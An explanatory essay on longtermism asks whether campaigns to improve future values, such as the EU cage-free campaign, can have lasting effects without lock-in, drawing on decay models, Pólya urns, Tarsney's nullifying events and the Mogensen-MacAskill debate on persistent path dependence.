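# Whether efforts to improve future values can have persistent effects without lock-in

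## The question and the terms it depends on

Longtermism is the view that people should give great weight to how their actions affect the distant future, including thousands or millions of years from now. Much of the work it inspires aims to prevent human extinction. A smaller body of work aims to make the future better by influencing what later societies value, how they govern themselves, and which beings they treat as mattering. That work matters over the long run only if its effects last, and critics doubt that they can unless somebody fixes the values of future people in advance.

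In 2018, for example, the animal-welfare organisation Compassion in World Farming launched a campaign against cages on European farms. Nearly 1.4 million Europeans signed its petition, according to Økologisk Nu's *Animal lovers rejoice after "historic victory"* (2026). In 2021 the European Commission, which drafts EU law, promised to propose a ban by the end of 2023. It missed the date, the campaigners sued, and on 25 November 2026 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission must publish a new timetable, but did not order a ban. The Commission owes the public a timetable only while it still intends to act, according to the European Institute for Animal Law & Policy's *EU Court Orders European Commission to Clarify Its Intentions on Cage-Free Reform* (2026). Leaked plans would give egg producers until 2040 to abandon cages, FarmingUK reported in *EU egg producers could have until 2040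 to abandon cages* (2026).

Suppose a ban on cages takes full effect in 2040, and that without the campaign European farmers would have stopped using them in 2060 anyway because tastes or costs had changed. Then the campaign spares twenty years' worth of hens and pigs a life in confinement, which is a great deal of good. But a hundred years from now, Europe's farms would be the same with or without the campaign. In 10,000 years, twice the span of recorded history, the EU will very probably be gone and there may be no farms at all. In a million years, it is hard to name anything that would differ because of a petition in 2018, unless the campaign had changed something lasting, such as the moral outlook of whichever civilisation went on to settle other planets.

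### Why the million-year figure matters to anyone

Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, start from the observation that an astronomical number of people could exist in the future. They add the moral claim that when something happens makes no difference to how much it matters. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, estimate how many people there could be. If humanity lasts as long as a typical mammalian species, it has more than 200,000 years left, and the Earth could stay habitable for about a billion years. Their most restrictive estimate is 10¹⁴ future lives, based on ten billion lives a century for a million years. Their main estimate, which allows for space settlement and conscious digital minds, is 10²⁴. Even on the most restrictive estimate, reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point is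 worth a million lives in expectation.

This matters for action only if people can affect the far future in ways they can foresee. Preventing extinction seems to meet that condition because extinction is permanent, but it is only one way to improve the future. *Better Futures*, a series of essays from the research organisation Forethought, treats the expected value of the future as roughly S × F. S (Surviving) is the probability that humanity avoids a near-term catastrophe such as extinction or permanent disempowerment. F (Flourishing) is how good the future will be if humanity does avoid such a catastrophe, as a share of the best that is feasible.

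In Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill gives an example in which S is 80% and F is 10%, figures close to his own views, so the future is worth 8% of the best feasible one. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise that to 10%. Raising F to 100% without reducing the risk would raise it to 80%, a gain 36 times as large. Nobody can solve either problem completely, so the factor of 36 compares the room for improvement on each rather than what anyone could achieve. MacAskill concedes that work on Flourishing is probably the less tractable of the two. A large part of the reason is that its effects may not persist.

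The objection is that the effects of any attempt to improve values wash out over a long enough time unless the values become locked in, and that locking in values is dangerous because it would prevent later moral progress as well as later moral decline. If both claims are true, the only lasting improvements to values are ones that nobody should want to make. In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, Schwitzgebel (2023) extends the doubt about lasting effects to the prevention of extinction. He argues that nobody can justify believing that any action available now will have a non-negligible good influence a billion years from now.

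### Persistence, washing out and path dependence

Persistence is how long an action or event continues to make a difference, compared with what would have happened without it. If a campaign brings about cage-free farming in 2040, but it would have arrived in 2060 anyway, the campaign's effect lasts twenty years, even if cage-free farming itself lasts five hundred.

MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, give a formal version. Let T be how long some state of affairs lasts, given the event, and let ΔT and ΔV be the changes that the event makes to its duration and to the value it contributes. Then

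ΔV = (ΔV/ΔT) × T × (ΔT/T).

The three factors are significance (average value per year of the added time), persistence and contingency. The equation is true by construction, and it is useful because it splits one hard estimate into three that people can argue about separately. In the cages example, T is 500 years and contingency is 20/500, or 0.04. So MacAskill and colleagues use "persistence" for the whole 500 years and "contingency" to account for the comparison with the other history. Whether an effect washes out depends on the product of persistence and contingency, which is 20 years here.

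In writing about history, "contingency" often refers more loosely to how easily a moral or institutional change could have failed to happen or gone another way. Its opposite is convergence, the tendency of societies or reflective agents to reach similar values from different starting points. If every rich society eventually gives up cages, a campaign against them can change only when that happens.

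Under uncertainty, the framework uses expected durations, which makes a large difference here. If the campaign has a one-in-a-million chance of adding 100 million years of decent treatment of animals, that chance adds 100 years to the expected duration, five times the twenty years in the example. Much longtermist reasoning works this way, and a good deal of the scepticism about it rests on doubt that anyone could know the chance is one in a million rather than one in a trillion.

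An action's effect washes out when it fades until later outcomes are about the same as if no one had taken the action. In a note to Forethought's *Better Futures* essays, MacAskill defines this in terms of *predictable* difference. The qualifier is needed because almost any act changes who meets whom and which children are born, so its actual consequences probably never stop. Greaves and MacAskill accept this, and point out that the serious version of the objection concerns what an agent could expect at the time of acting. Unforeseeable consequences may be vast, but they give no reason to act one way or the other.

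Path dependence is the dependence of later outcomes on which of several possible earlier events happened. Plenty of things have it without mattering much, the layout of the QWERTY keyboard among them. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill sets out what it would take to answer the washing-out objection. There have to be effects that meet three conditions:

1. They are path-dependent: they could easily not have occurred if history had gone differently.
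2. They are extremely persistent: they can be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, assuming that lifetime is long.
3. They have predictable expected value: they should change what one thinks the future is worth, even the very distant future.

He calls the combination persistent path dependence. If farmers would have given up cages anyway in 2060, the cage campaign fails the first condition. If Europe would otherwise have kept its cages for good, the campaign meets the first condition but must also meet the second, which is very demanding. A reform that lasted 10,000 years would cover 1% of a million-year civilisation and 0.001% of a billion-year one, so the longer one expects civilisation to last, the harder the condition is to meet. An effect can fall well short of the second condition and still be one of the most important that anyone has ever had.

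### Two meanings of lock-in

Writers use "lock-in" in a stronger and a weaker sense. Holden Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century"*, uses it for a state in which key facts about society, such as who holds power or which ideologies dominate, stay fixed indefinitely, plausibly for billions of years. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) likewise applies it to aspects of the future that are almost impossible to change.

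*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) instead defines lock-in in terms of uncertainty. The paper is about whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all tasks at least as well and as cheaply as a person, could keep institutions stable for millions of years. Under its definition, a feature of the world is locked in at some time if there is notable uncertainty before that time about how the feature will turn out in the long run, and much less uncertainty afterward, with far fewer outcomes that have a non-trivial chance. Human extinction would qualify, as would an event in which independent groups set off into space in different directions and could never coordinate again.

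They worry most about global value lock-in. Before it happens, powerful actors might end up adopting any of many different values. Afterwards, all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any will adopt values outside it. Lock-in need not be permanent, but they have in mind lock-in lasting at least millions of years.

They depart from Ord because his test is whether somebody is able to make a change. Suppose rulers design their successors to dislike a certain reform. The successors have the power to carry it out but will never use it. Is the reform impossible? In the same Forethought essay, MacAskill makes a very similar point and regards "could but won't" cases as among the central ones.

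He illustrates the uncertainty-based definition with a rivalry between two great powers. Either the United States or China might become globally dominant once someone has built superintelligent AI that does what its makers intend, and the winner's system of government may change a great deal afterwards. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten forms of government are equally likely, as seen from today, to be in place at some far-off date, and that each power's victory would leave a different five possible. The winner's society might then move among its five forever, through revolutions and restorations, without settling on one. The victory would still be a lock-in event, because it would have ruled out half the possibilities. It would hardly be one if the two sets of five shared most of their members.

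Lock-in in this sense comes in degrees, and MacAskill concludes that it is just a large amount of predictable path dependence, with no sharp cutoff. He expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. As Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge, this definition does not distinguish a rash decision to make today's best guess permanent from the settled outlook of a society that has thought for a long time and remains willing to change its mind, but probably won't. Most people who call lock-in dangerous have the rash decision in mind. Whether an effect can last without being locked in therefore depends heavily on which sense of lock-in is meant.

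Entrenchment means making a rule or a holder of power harder to remove than usual, but not impossible to remove. An example is a constitutional clause that only a two-thirds vote can amend. A plastic period is a time when small efforts can change outcomes that later become hard to change. In the example of the rival powers, it is the years when either could still win.

### Values, procedures, power and exclusions

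People may want quite different things to last, and the danger depends on what lasts. They may want to preserve particular values, such as the belief that a hen's suffering counts or reverence for one religion, but then any mistake in those values lasts too.

They may instead want to hand down good procedures for revising values and leave the values themselves open. A society's reflective process is the set of procedures by which it examines and revises its values. Finnveden and colleagues describe an institution that is stable against everything except a few endorsed sources of change, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. MacAskill describes a related goal, "viatopia", a condition from which society can steer itself towards the best outcomes, whatever they turn out to be. In the cage case, the court left the ban to the Commission's discretion but ruled that the duty to give petitioners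 an up-to-date timetable has no time limit. The campaign's most durable result so far may be a better procedure for answering European citizens, although the European Institute for Animal Law & Policy warns that the ruling could also discourage the Commission from promising dates at all.

The distribution of power can last while opinions change. A ruling group may stay in charge for centuries while its beliefs change in each one, and a family that keeps its land may spend the rent on very different causes over time. The danger in such cases is that some people never get a say.

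Finally, a society can exclude certain options and leave the rest open. A ban on cages does this, and so would a permanent ban on some weapons of mass destruction. Karnofsky, who finds lock-in frightening by default, allows that locking in human rights protections could be good. Exclusions and open procedures may also depend on each other. Elections, for example, do not stay open for long if a majority can vote to abolish them. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that some stability may be necessary to keep bad values from ever becoming locked in.

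### Why no single kind of evidence is enough

Recorded history covers about 5,000 years, or 0.5% of a million years. Nobody has observed the effects of a moral reform over the timescale in question, so every argument about their persistence relies on extrapolation, and different kinds of evidence are unreliable in different ways.

Mathematical models can calculate the value of a lasting effect that fades at a given rate, but the rate has to come from elsewhere. Philosophical argument can establish whether lasting influence implies lock-in in one sense or another, but not how often such influence occurs. Histories of moral change examine reforms that people fought for and won. Each reform happened only once, so historians cannot observe, for example, how the eighteenth century would have gone without the abolitionists. Statistical studies address this problem by comparing many places that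 differed in some old event, though they reach back centuries at most. Long records of constitutions and divisions of land show what survives and in what form, but the examples that lasted longest are also the ones people remember to study.

Societies have changed constantly so far, partly because rulers die and cannot choose their successors' values, and because new technologies upset old arrangements. MacAskill argues that advanced AI could remove several of these causes. He compares history to a game of roulette, in which the ball moves wildly and unpredictably before settling in one slot. If he is right, the historical record is a weak guide to a world after AGI, whether it shows effects fading or persisting.

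Engineering arguments about AI-run institutions address that world directly, but they mostly concern what is feasible, and Finnveden and colleagues explicitly make no strong claim about what is likely. Experiments on present AI systems and studies of how people change their minds when they deliberate provide measurements, but only of systems and groups far smaller and shorter-lived than a civilisation. Experts who estimate the value of lasting influence as a single number have to draw on all of this, and their answers depend heavily on which part they trust.

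## Mathematical models of how effects fade or last

The simplest version of the washing-out objection assumes that the effect of a moral reform decays exponentially. If 1% of the remaining effect disappears every year, about 37% is left after 100 years (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37) and about 0.004% after 1,000 years. Summed over all future years, the effect equals 100 years at full strength, and more than 99% of that total comes in the first five centuries. Whether civilisation then lasts another thousand years or another billion therefore makes almost no difference to the reform's value.

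A slower decay rate delays the fading but doesn't prevent it. At 0.01% a year, the total effect equals 10,000 years at full strength, and the effect takes 100,000 years to become as faint as the faster-decaying one was after 1,000. This arithmetic leaves out why an effect decays, and for values the reason matters a good deal.

### A society that can change its mind

Suppose a society either protects farm animals or doesn't, and each generation it has a 1% chance of switching in either direction. If the probability that it protects them now is b, the probability a generation later is 0.99b + 0.01(1 − b), which simplifies to 0.01 + 0.98b. If one such society starts with protection and another starts without it, the gap between their probabilities shrinks to 98% of its size each generation, because the 0.01 is the same for both and cancels.

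After 100 generations, the society that started with protection has a 57% chance of having it, and the other has a 43% chance. The gap between them is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 percentage points. After 1,000 generations, the gap is about two in a billion. Over all future generations, starting with protection adds an average of 50 generations of protection.

Each society switches at a rate of 1% a generation, but the gap between them closes at 2% because the society with the reform may lose it and the society without it may adopt it. In the cage example, the effect ended only because farmers would have abandoned cages by 2060 even without the reform.

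The general result behind this is the Ergodic Theorem, which Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, calls one of the most neglected theorems in historical analysis. It applies to any process with a finite number of states and fixed probabilities of moving between them, if every state can eventually lead to every other, however unlikely the route. In the long run, the share of time such a process spends in each state does not depend on where it began. Anyone who thinks that history matters in the long run therefore has to explain which condition fails.

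Page also separates two claims that people often confuse. One is that history affects what happens in a given period, and the other is that it affects the long-run pattern. In his example of the American West, which regions gained people in 1852 depended on where settlers had gone in the previous three years, but people would eventually have moved from Ohio to California even without the gold strike near Sutter's Mill.

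Given the theorem, one obvious way to have a lasting effect is to change the probabilities themselves. Suppose a reform also halves the chance of losing protection, from 1% to 0.5% a generation. For as long as the lower rate holds, the society spends two-thirds of its time with protection instead of half, and it remains free to change its mind throughout. But if later generations can restore the old rate, then having the lower rate is another state that a society can enter and leave, and its influence fades like that of any other state.

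### Tarsney's nullifying events

The philosopher Christian Tarsney includes the same double risk in a model of the far future in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*. He considers actions that try to put the world into a good state, in the hope that it will stay there and would otherwise have stayed out. Such an action has long-run benefits only if the good state and its absence are both persistent. Tarsney calls anything that later forces the world into or out of the good state an "exogenous nullifying event". After the first such event, the original action no longer makes a difference.

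If nullifying events arrive at a constant combined rate r, the chance that none has occurred by time t is e^(−rt). The expected value of the action is then

EV = p × ∫ v(t) e^(−rt) dt,

where p is how much the action raises the probability of starting in the good state, and v(t) is how much better that state is than its absence, per year, at time t.

Tarsney's worked example compares spending $1 million on preventing extinction with spending it on public health in poor countries, which he assumes would buy 10,000 years of healthy life. He deliberately chooses numbers unfavourable to longtermism. To estimate p, the amount by which the $1 million raises humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years, he supposes that devoting all human labour over that period to survival would raise the chance by one percentage point. A million dollars buys two trillionths of that labour, so p is 2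 × 10⁻¹⁴. He counts only benefits that come more than a thousand years from now.

He then runs two versions. In the steady-state version, humanity stays on Earth and produces 6 billion years of healthy life each year, for up to 500 million years. In the cubic-growth version, humanity spreads through space at a tenth of the speed of light and supports an average of 300 million people per star, so v grows roughly with the cube of time. The table gives the value of the extinction grant as a multiple of the public-health grant.

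| Nullifying events per year (r) | Average wait for one | Humanity stays on Earth | Humanity settles space |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000 years | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 years | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 0.00001 | 100,000 years | 0.0012 | 33,200 |
| 0.000001 | 1 million years | 0.012 | 47 million |

With space settlement, the extinction grant is better if r, the annual rate of nullifying events, is below about 0.000135, or one event every 7,400 years. If humanity stays on Earth, r has to be below 0.000000012, or one event every 83 million years. The second threshold is very hard to meet, but it is also sensitive to the other assumptions. If p were one in ten billion and the solar system held a hundred times as much value as it does today, the threshold would rise to 0.006.

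The two columns also respond differently to r. Making an effect ten times as durable makes it about ten times as valuable on Earth, but can make it 10,000 times as valuable in an expanding civilisation, where it also reaches up to a thousand times as many stars. Even so, the relevant future may be shorter than longtermists tend to suggest. When r is 0.00001, 99% of the value arrives within about a million years.

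Tarsney chose extinction because it is easy to quantify, and he expects changes to values or institutions to do worse. People can undo such changes fairly easily, or make them later if nobody makes them now, so r is probably higher. A reform that had a 1% chance each year of happening anyway would have an r of at least 0.01, far above either of his main thresholds. A higher p might still offset some of this disadvantage, because a campaign's chance of changing a law is far higher than two in a hundred trillion.

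Uncertainty about r strengthens the longtermist case, because the expected amount of an effect that lasts is greater than the average decay rate implies. Suppose an effect is equally likely to decay at 1% a year or at 0.01%. At the average rate of about 0.5%, only 0.6% of the effect would remain after 1,000 years. But the expected amount remaining is 45%, because about 90% remains if the rate is 0.01%. Tarsney points out that the longer an effect goes without a nullifying event, the more likely it is that the rate was low all along, so the effective rate falls over time. He calculates that the extinction grant is worth at least 47 times the public-health grant if there is one chance in a thousand that humanity settles space and, given that it does, one chance in a thousand that r is a millionth or less. That conclusion relies on very small probabilities of very large payoffs, and Tarsney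 is uneasy about it.

### States that nobody leaves

In another version of the two-society model, a society that protects animals can never stop, while one that doesn't still has a 1% chance of starting in each generation. This is lock-in in the strictest sense, but the effect of the starting point still fades. The society that starts without protection has a 37% chance of still lacking it after 100 generations, but only a 0.004% chance after 1,000. Both societies end up protecting animals, and the one that starts with protection has it 100 generations sooner on average.

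By Finnveden and colleagues' definition, adopting protection would not count as a lock-in event here, because the long-run outcome was never uncertain. The economist Paul David calls systems of this kind "pre-destined". In *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'* (2000), he argues that history can matter in the long run only if a system has at least two states, or groups of states, that it can enter but not leave.

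An undecided society might have, in each generation, a 1% chance of settling permanently on protecting animals and a 1% chance of settling permanently on ignoring them. Each outcome is then 50% likely. If campaigners raise the first chance to 1.5% and keep it there until the society settles, protection becomes 60% likely, and this ten-point increase does not fade. If they instead halve both chances, the society takes twice as long to settle on average, but each outcome is still 50% likely.

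David defines a path-dependent process as one that cannot "shake free" of its history, meaning that its history changes its long-run probabilities. He uses "lock-in" in a milder sense than the model above. In his sense, a system is locked in when it enters a region around a stable arrangement and cannot escape without an outside shock. One such shock began in the 1950s, when microwave transmission started to undermine the rules that had governed the American telephone industry, which eventually led to the break-up of AT&T. David also notes that people can remain in an arrangement they would all happily leave together, because they cannot coordinate the move.

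If the model includes the shocks, a state that is locked in by David's standard has a very small chance of exit. Suppose that chance is one in a million per generation, in both directions. No state is final, and the Ergodic Theorem applies, so the starting point eventually stops mattering. But the gap between the two societies takes about 350,000 generations to halve, or nearly 9 million years at 25 years a generation. Page grants that when a process takes that long to reach its long-run pattern, the pattern can be meaningless as a prediction.

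### Urns that never settle on one colour

In all of these models, an early event has a permanent influence only if some states are permanent too. In the Pólya urn, early events can have a permanent influence even though no state is permanent. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. At each step, a ball is drawn at random and returned with another of the same colour, and this repeats forever. As the urn fills, the share of red balls settles on a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Both colours can still be drawn at every step.

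Suppose red stands for institutions that protect animals, and someone adds one extra red ball before the first draw. The urn then holds two red balls and one blue, so red's share is 2/3. The next draw is red with probability 2/3, which raises the share to 3/4, and blue with probability 1/3, which lowers it to 1/2. The expected share after the draw is therefore still 2/3. The same holds at every later step, so the expected final share is also 2/3, compared with 1/2 without the extra ball.

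Adding a red ball later has much less effect. In an evenly split urn of 102 balls, one extra red ball raises the expected final share of red from 50% to 52/103, an increase of about half a percentage point, compared with nearly seventeen at the start. By that stage there is roughly a 95% chance that red's final share will lie between 40% and 60%. The urn thus has a plastic period that ends gradually.

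It is also a clear example of what MacAskill calls persistent path dependence, since the extra ball's effect on the expected share never fades and is exactly predictable, even though the final share is not. Tarsney mentions another process with this property. If a society's moral quality moves up or down one step each period with equal probability, a push from +2 to +3 raises its expected position by one step at every future date, although it won't keep the society at +3 or even above +2. After 10,000 periods, random movement will typically have carried the society about 100 steps from where it began, so nobody could detect the push from the society's position. But if there is a best and a worst possible society, the number of steps is finite, so the Ergodic Theorem applies again and the push's effect fades toward zero.

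Economists began using urn models to study technologies that improve as more people adopt them. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, models people choosing between such technologies and finds that small events can determine which one dominates the market, rather than always averaging out. The winner may be the worse technology even if every individual chose rationally. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, adds that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not displace the winner, and that lock-in can be stronger when people anticipate what later adopters will choose. Moral norms could work similarly, since a norm is easier to follow when others follow it and expect it to spread.

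Page proves that this sort of feedback, known as increasing returns, is neither necessary nor sufficient for history to affect the long run. For example, electric cars outsold petrol cars at first, and both became cheaper and more convenient as they spread. But a driver could carry petrol in a can, and most Americans lived outside the cities, where there was little electricity. Page thinks petrol would probably win almost every time if history were rerun a million times. Similarly, a moral movement that gathers strength as it grows may have been bound to win anyway, in which case an early push made little lasting difference.

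A small change to the rules can stop the urn's early history from mattering in the long run. In what Page calls the Balancing Process, each drawn ball goes back with another of the opposite colour, as when a victory for one side provokes the other to organise. Every such urn tends towards half red and half blue. One extra red ball at the start raises red's expected share by nearly seventeen percentage points at first, but after 100 draws the advantage shrinks to about a hundredth of a point. In his Forgetting Process, added balls match the colour drawn but leave the urn after a fixed number of rounds, so only the recent past matters.

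Societies also reinterpret their past, which ordinary urn models do not represent. In *Revised-Path Dependence*, Bednar, Page and Toole (2012) show that in a process where each new outcome overwrites a randomly chosen earlier one, all the outcomes eventually become identical. If people keep reinterpreting old events in light of present values, a society could therefore drift into uniformity without anyone planning it.

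Page reserves "path dependence" for processes in which the *order* of past events can matter. He calls the Pólya urn "phat-dependent" instead, because three red draws and one blue leave the same urn in any order. The urn is still path-dependent by David's definition and in the sense used in the rest of these sections.

### Risks that fall over time

The probabilities so far have been fixed or have depended on which balls are in the urn, but a regime could also use its time in power to make itself safer. In Forethought's essay on persistent path dependence, MacAskill imagines the leaders of a world government who can very probably stay in power for 10 years. They use those years to secure another 20, then use the 20 to secure another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". It means a regime might pass the point of no return well before anyone has the technology to lock anything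 in for good.

MacAskill gives no figures for the risks, and the conclusion depends on them. Suppose the regime has a 20% chance of falling in each period, however long the period is. The chance that it is still in power is about 2.5% after a million years, or about seventeen periods, and about 0.3% after a billion years. That chance keeps shrinking towards zero, so the regime is still bound to fall eventually, even though its risk *per year* halves from each period to the next.

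A regime with a 20% risk of ending every ten years lasts about 45 years on average and has essentially no chance of lasting a thousand. If the 20% risk instead applies to periods that start at ten years and double in length each time, the regime's expected time in power during the next million years is roughly 36,000 years. An effect of this kind fades much more slowly than one with a constant yearly risk, though there is no date after which it is safe.

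Now suppose that the risk also halves in each period, from 20% to 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%. The chance of surviving every period is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 and so on, which settles at about 65%, so the regime can now last indefinitely. This depends on the risks adding up to a finite total over all future periods, as these do (40%). Risks of 20%, 10%, 6.7%, 5% and so on (20% divided by the number of the period) also shrink forever, but their sum grows without limit, so every regime that faces them eventually falls. About half would still survive the first seventeen periods, which together last more than a million years.

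Any annual risk that the regime cannot reduce brings back constant decay. If that risk is one in 100,000, the probability of surviving it for a million years is about 0.005%. MacAskill argues that advanced AI could remove several causes of upheaval, but that would not suffice unless the total risk from all causes fell towards zero quickly enough.

### Effects that last but that nobody can foresee

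The models so far concern whether an effect lasts; whether anyone can foresee it needs a separate model. The philosopher David Thorstad, whose argument Harris sets out in *Summary: The scope of longtermism*, calls a failure to last "rapid diminution" and uses "washing out" only for a failure of prediction.

Suppose an altruist estimates how much good an action will do in each future year. The estimate is right on average but noisy, and the noise grows with distance. Before looking at any evidence, the altruist expects the action to do neither good nor harm. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, then tells the altruist to multiply the estimate for year t by

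D(t) = 1 / (1 + f(t)/σ²),

where f(t) is the variance of the noise and σ² is the variance of the benefits that the altruist thought possible beforehand. The altruist does not care any less about later people. The estimate simply contains less information about them.

If the noise grows in proportion to time and matches σ² after a century, the altruist should believe half of the estimate for year 100, 9% of it for year 1,000 and 0.01% of it for year one million. These fractions fall far more slowly than they would under constant decay. In theory, a benefit that seems likely to last forever is then worth an infinite amount, but the total accumulates so slowly that a million years of it are worth about as much as 920 years with no noise. If the noise instead grows with the square of time, all of eternity is worth about 157 years. The total is finite whenever the noise grows as a power of time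 greater than one.

Rethink Priorities' *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating* estimates how quickly the noise in predictions grows over horizons of 1 to 20 years, by comparing statistical predictions with the results of randomised trials in development economics. The noise increased fairly gradually and roughly in proportion to time, although the data had limited power to detect a curve. Extending this trend to a million years means extrapolating to 50,000 times the longest horizon studied, and the trials concerned poverty programmes, not moral change.

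The noise model also fits lock-in badly. When a society might settle permanently on either of two outlooks, the next century may be harder to forecast than the distant future. Once the society has settled, a forecast for year 10,000 is nearly as good as one for year 1,000.

### What one would have to measure

To choose between these models for values, one would first want to know how often societies that have adopted a value abandon it and how often societies that lack it adopt it. Histories of a reform tend to focus on whether it survived, but the rate at which other societies adopted the same value without the reform matters just as much, because the reform's effect fades at the sum of the two rates.

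It would also help to know whether the chance of reversal falls as a value gets older. If it does, assuming a constant decay rate is too pessimistic, but the fall could have two causes. Values may become harder to dislodge with age, as the escape-velocity model requires. Or some values may have been sturdier from the beginning, and after a few centuries only those remain, which lowers the average risk. Telling these explanations apart requires following similar values in similar societies and measuring what made some of them sturdier at the outset.

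The process may resemble a Pólya urn if each country that bans cages makes the next ban more likely, or the balancing version if bans provoke a backlash that makes the next one less likely. In either case, one also needs to know how many balls the urn already holds, because an extra ball among three matters more than thirty times as much as one among 103. Nobody has an agreed way to count how many moral "draws" humanity has already made.

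Even excellent historical data would not settle whether values can last over the longest timescales. Suppose historians found 100 independent societies that had each kept some value for 1,000 years without a single reversal. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, those 100,000 society-years would rule out a yearly risk of reversal above 3 in 100,000 with 95% confidence. A value with that risk would last about 33,000 years on average, and its chance of lasting a million years would be about one in ten trillion. Real societies also copy and conquer one another, so the number of independent cases is much smaller than the number of societies. Page notes that showing a state is final requires showing that no path leads out of it, which no record of the past can do.

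## Does a lasting effect have to be a locked-in one?

In March 2025 the philosopher Andreas Mogensen put the washing-out objection to MacAskill in a written online debate, Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025). Extinction is forever, Mogensen wrote, but changes to values and institutions seem "far more vulnerable to wash-out" unless some lock-in event preserves them. Many people who agree also think that preserving values would be a bad idea. Written out in steps, the full argument is:

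1. Improving values matters for the long run only if the effects last.
2. Effects on values fade unless something holds them in place.
3. Holding them in place is lock-in.
4. Lock-in is dangerous, because present values are probably mistaken.

According to this argument, work on values is futile if its effects fade and dangerous if they last. That conclusion follows only if "lock-in" means the same thing in premises 3 and 4, and it is hard to find a meaning that makes both premises true.

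### What has to last

Premise 1 is hard to deny but easy to misread. It requires a lasting difference to the expected value of the future, which a reform can make even if the reform itself disappears. In his reply to Mogensen, MacAskill called this a "billiards dynamic", in which an action today affects a later lock-in event, which affects everything after it. Suppose a ban on cages changes how Europeans think about non-human minds, and in 2060 those Europeans help draft a permanent charter of rights for digital beings. The campaign would then have mattered in the long run even if nobody kept hens by 2100.

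MacAskill suggests the American founding as a possible example in the Forethought essay on persistent path dependence. The founders wrote liberal values into a constitution, and those values have lasted, in modified form, for more than two centuries. If the United States builds superintelligent AI first and bases AI-enforced institutions on those values, the founders will have influenced the very distant future even though they had no way to lock it in.

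This reply still gives lock-in a large role. MacAskill told Mogensen that most of the long-term impact of path dependence comes through later lock-in events, so on his view something usually does have to hold the effect in place eventually. But the reformer doesn't have to cause the lock-in. If a lock-in event would have happened anyway, someone who improves the values people bring to it has not made the future more rigid.

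### Whether effects fade by default

Premise 2 is false if it is about everything an action causes. The philosophers G. E. Moore and J. J. C. Smart suggested that an act's effects die away with time, which Smart compared to ripples on a pond. Greaves rejects this in *Cluelessness*, because even trivial acts affect which children are born. She also denies that the good and bad effects will cancel out. If the effects are independent and as likely to be good as bad, they add up like the random steps in Tarsney's example, so their net total tends to move further from zero as their number grows.

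However, only foreseeable effects can guide a decision, and the sceptics have a better case about those. In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad says he thinks the best available option rarely has expected long-run benefits larger than the short-run effects of every alternative, partly because large and lasting effects are improbable. Half a century after the American bombing of Japan and Vietnam, economists found no statistically significant differences in population, poverty or consumption between the most and least bombed areas. Hiroshima and Nagasaki regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. This evidence bears only indirectly on values, since people may rebuild a city much more readily than they return to an old belief.

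Thorstad also argues that people are unaware of most of the options that would have enormous long-run benefits. For example, treating seventeen particular children for blindness on exactly the right days might greatly improve the course of history. But a donor with $5,000 has no way to find those children, and in practice chooses among half a dozen well-known charities.

Thorstad allows for exceptions. In the 1990s the US Congress funded a search for dangerous asteroids, which has since mapped about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across, for $70 million. Preventing extinction can have a lasting effect, astronomers have a good record of long-range prediction, and Congress already knew of a feasible programme. He is willing to grant that the search's long-run benefits outweighed anything else the money could have done in the short run. Campaigns to change values usually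 have neither such a strong record of prediction nor such an obvious reason to expect their effects to last.

MacAskill argues that advanced AI could remove old causes of upheaval. This is a claim about what might hold effects in place, so it is compatible with premise 2. The premise still holds as a presumption, so anyone who expects a particular reform to have lasting effects has to explain what will sustain them.

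### Whether everything that lasts is locked in

The Pólya urn is a counterexample to premise 3 in principle, because one extra ball at the start permanently changes the expected outcome, even though no state is final. But the urn keeps a perfect record of its past. Societies burn archives, suffer invasions and reinterpret their history, so something has to maintain their memory of early events.

A more practical reply is that people can preserve a procedure or a ban while leaving their values open. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) proposes reauthorisation clauses for major treaties on digital rights and space resources, so that later generations have to approve them again. It also proposes a temporary ban on acquiring resources in space. Both measures keep a rule in place for a while so that nobody can lock in something more important too early.

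A renewal rule that lasted a million years would itself be locked in, and it wouldn't be neutral, since someone has to decide who votes on renewal. But locking in the rule is much less dangerous than locking in the treaty it applies to. If a treaty contains a moral mistake and comes up for renewal every thirty years, later generations get more than 33,000 chances to correct it in a million years. A mistake about who can vote is more worrying, because the people with the most reason to object can't vote to change it.

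Whether something counts as locked in also depends on how finely we describe it. Forethought imagines a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live happily, choose among many cultures and keep making scientific discoveries. MacAskill points out that if such a society lasted for thousands of years, few people would call it locked in. But if we describe it coarsely enough, for example as "people are free and happy", it stays in the same state the whole time.

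There are also many intermediate cases. In *What We Owe the Future* (quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*), MacAskill compares Chinese philosophy during the Hundred Schools of Thought to molten glass. By the Song dynasty, more than a thousand years later, the glass had set, and ideological change, though still possible, was much harder. Such entrenchment can make an early influence last for a very long time without making it permanent.

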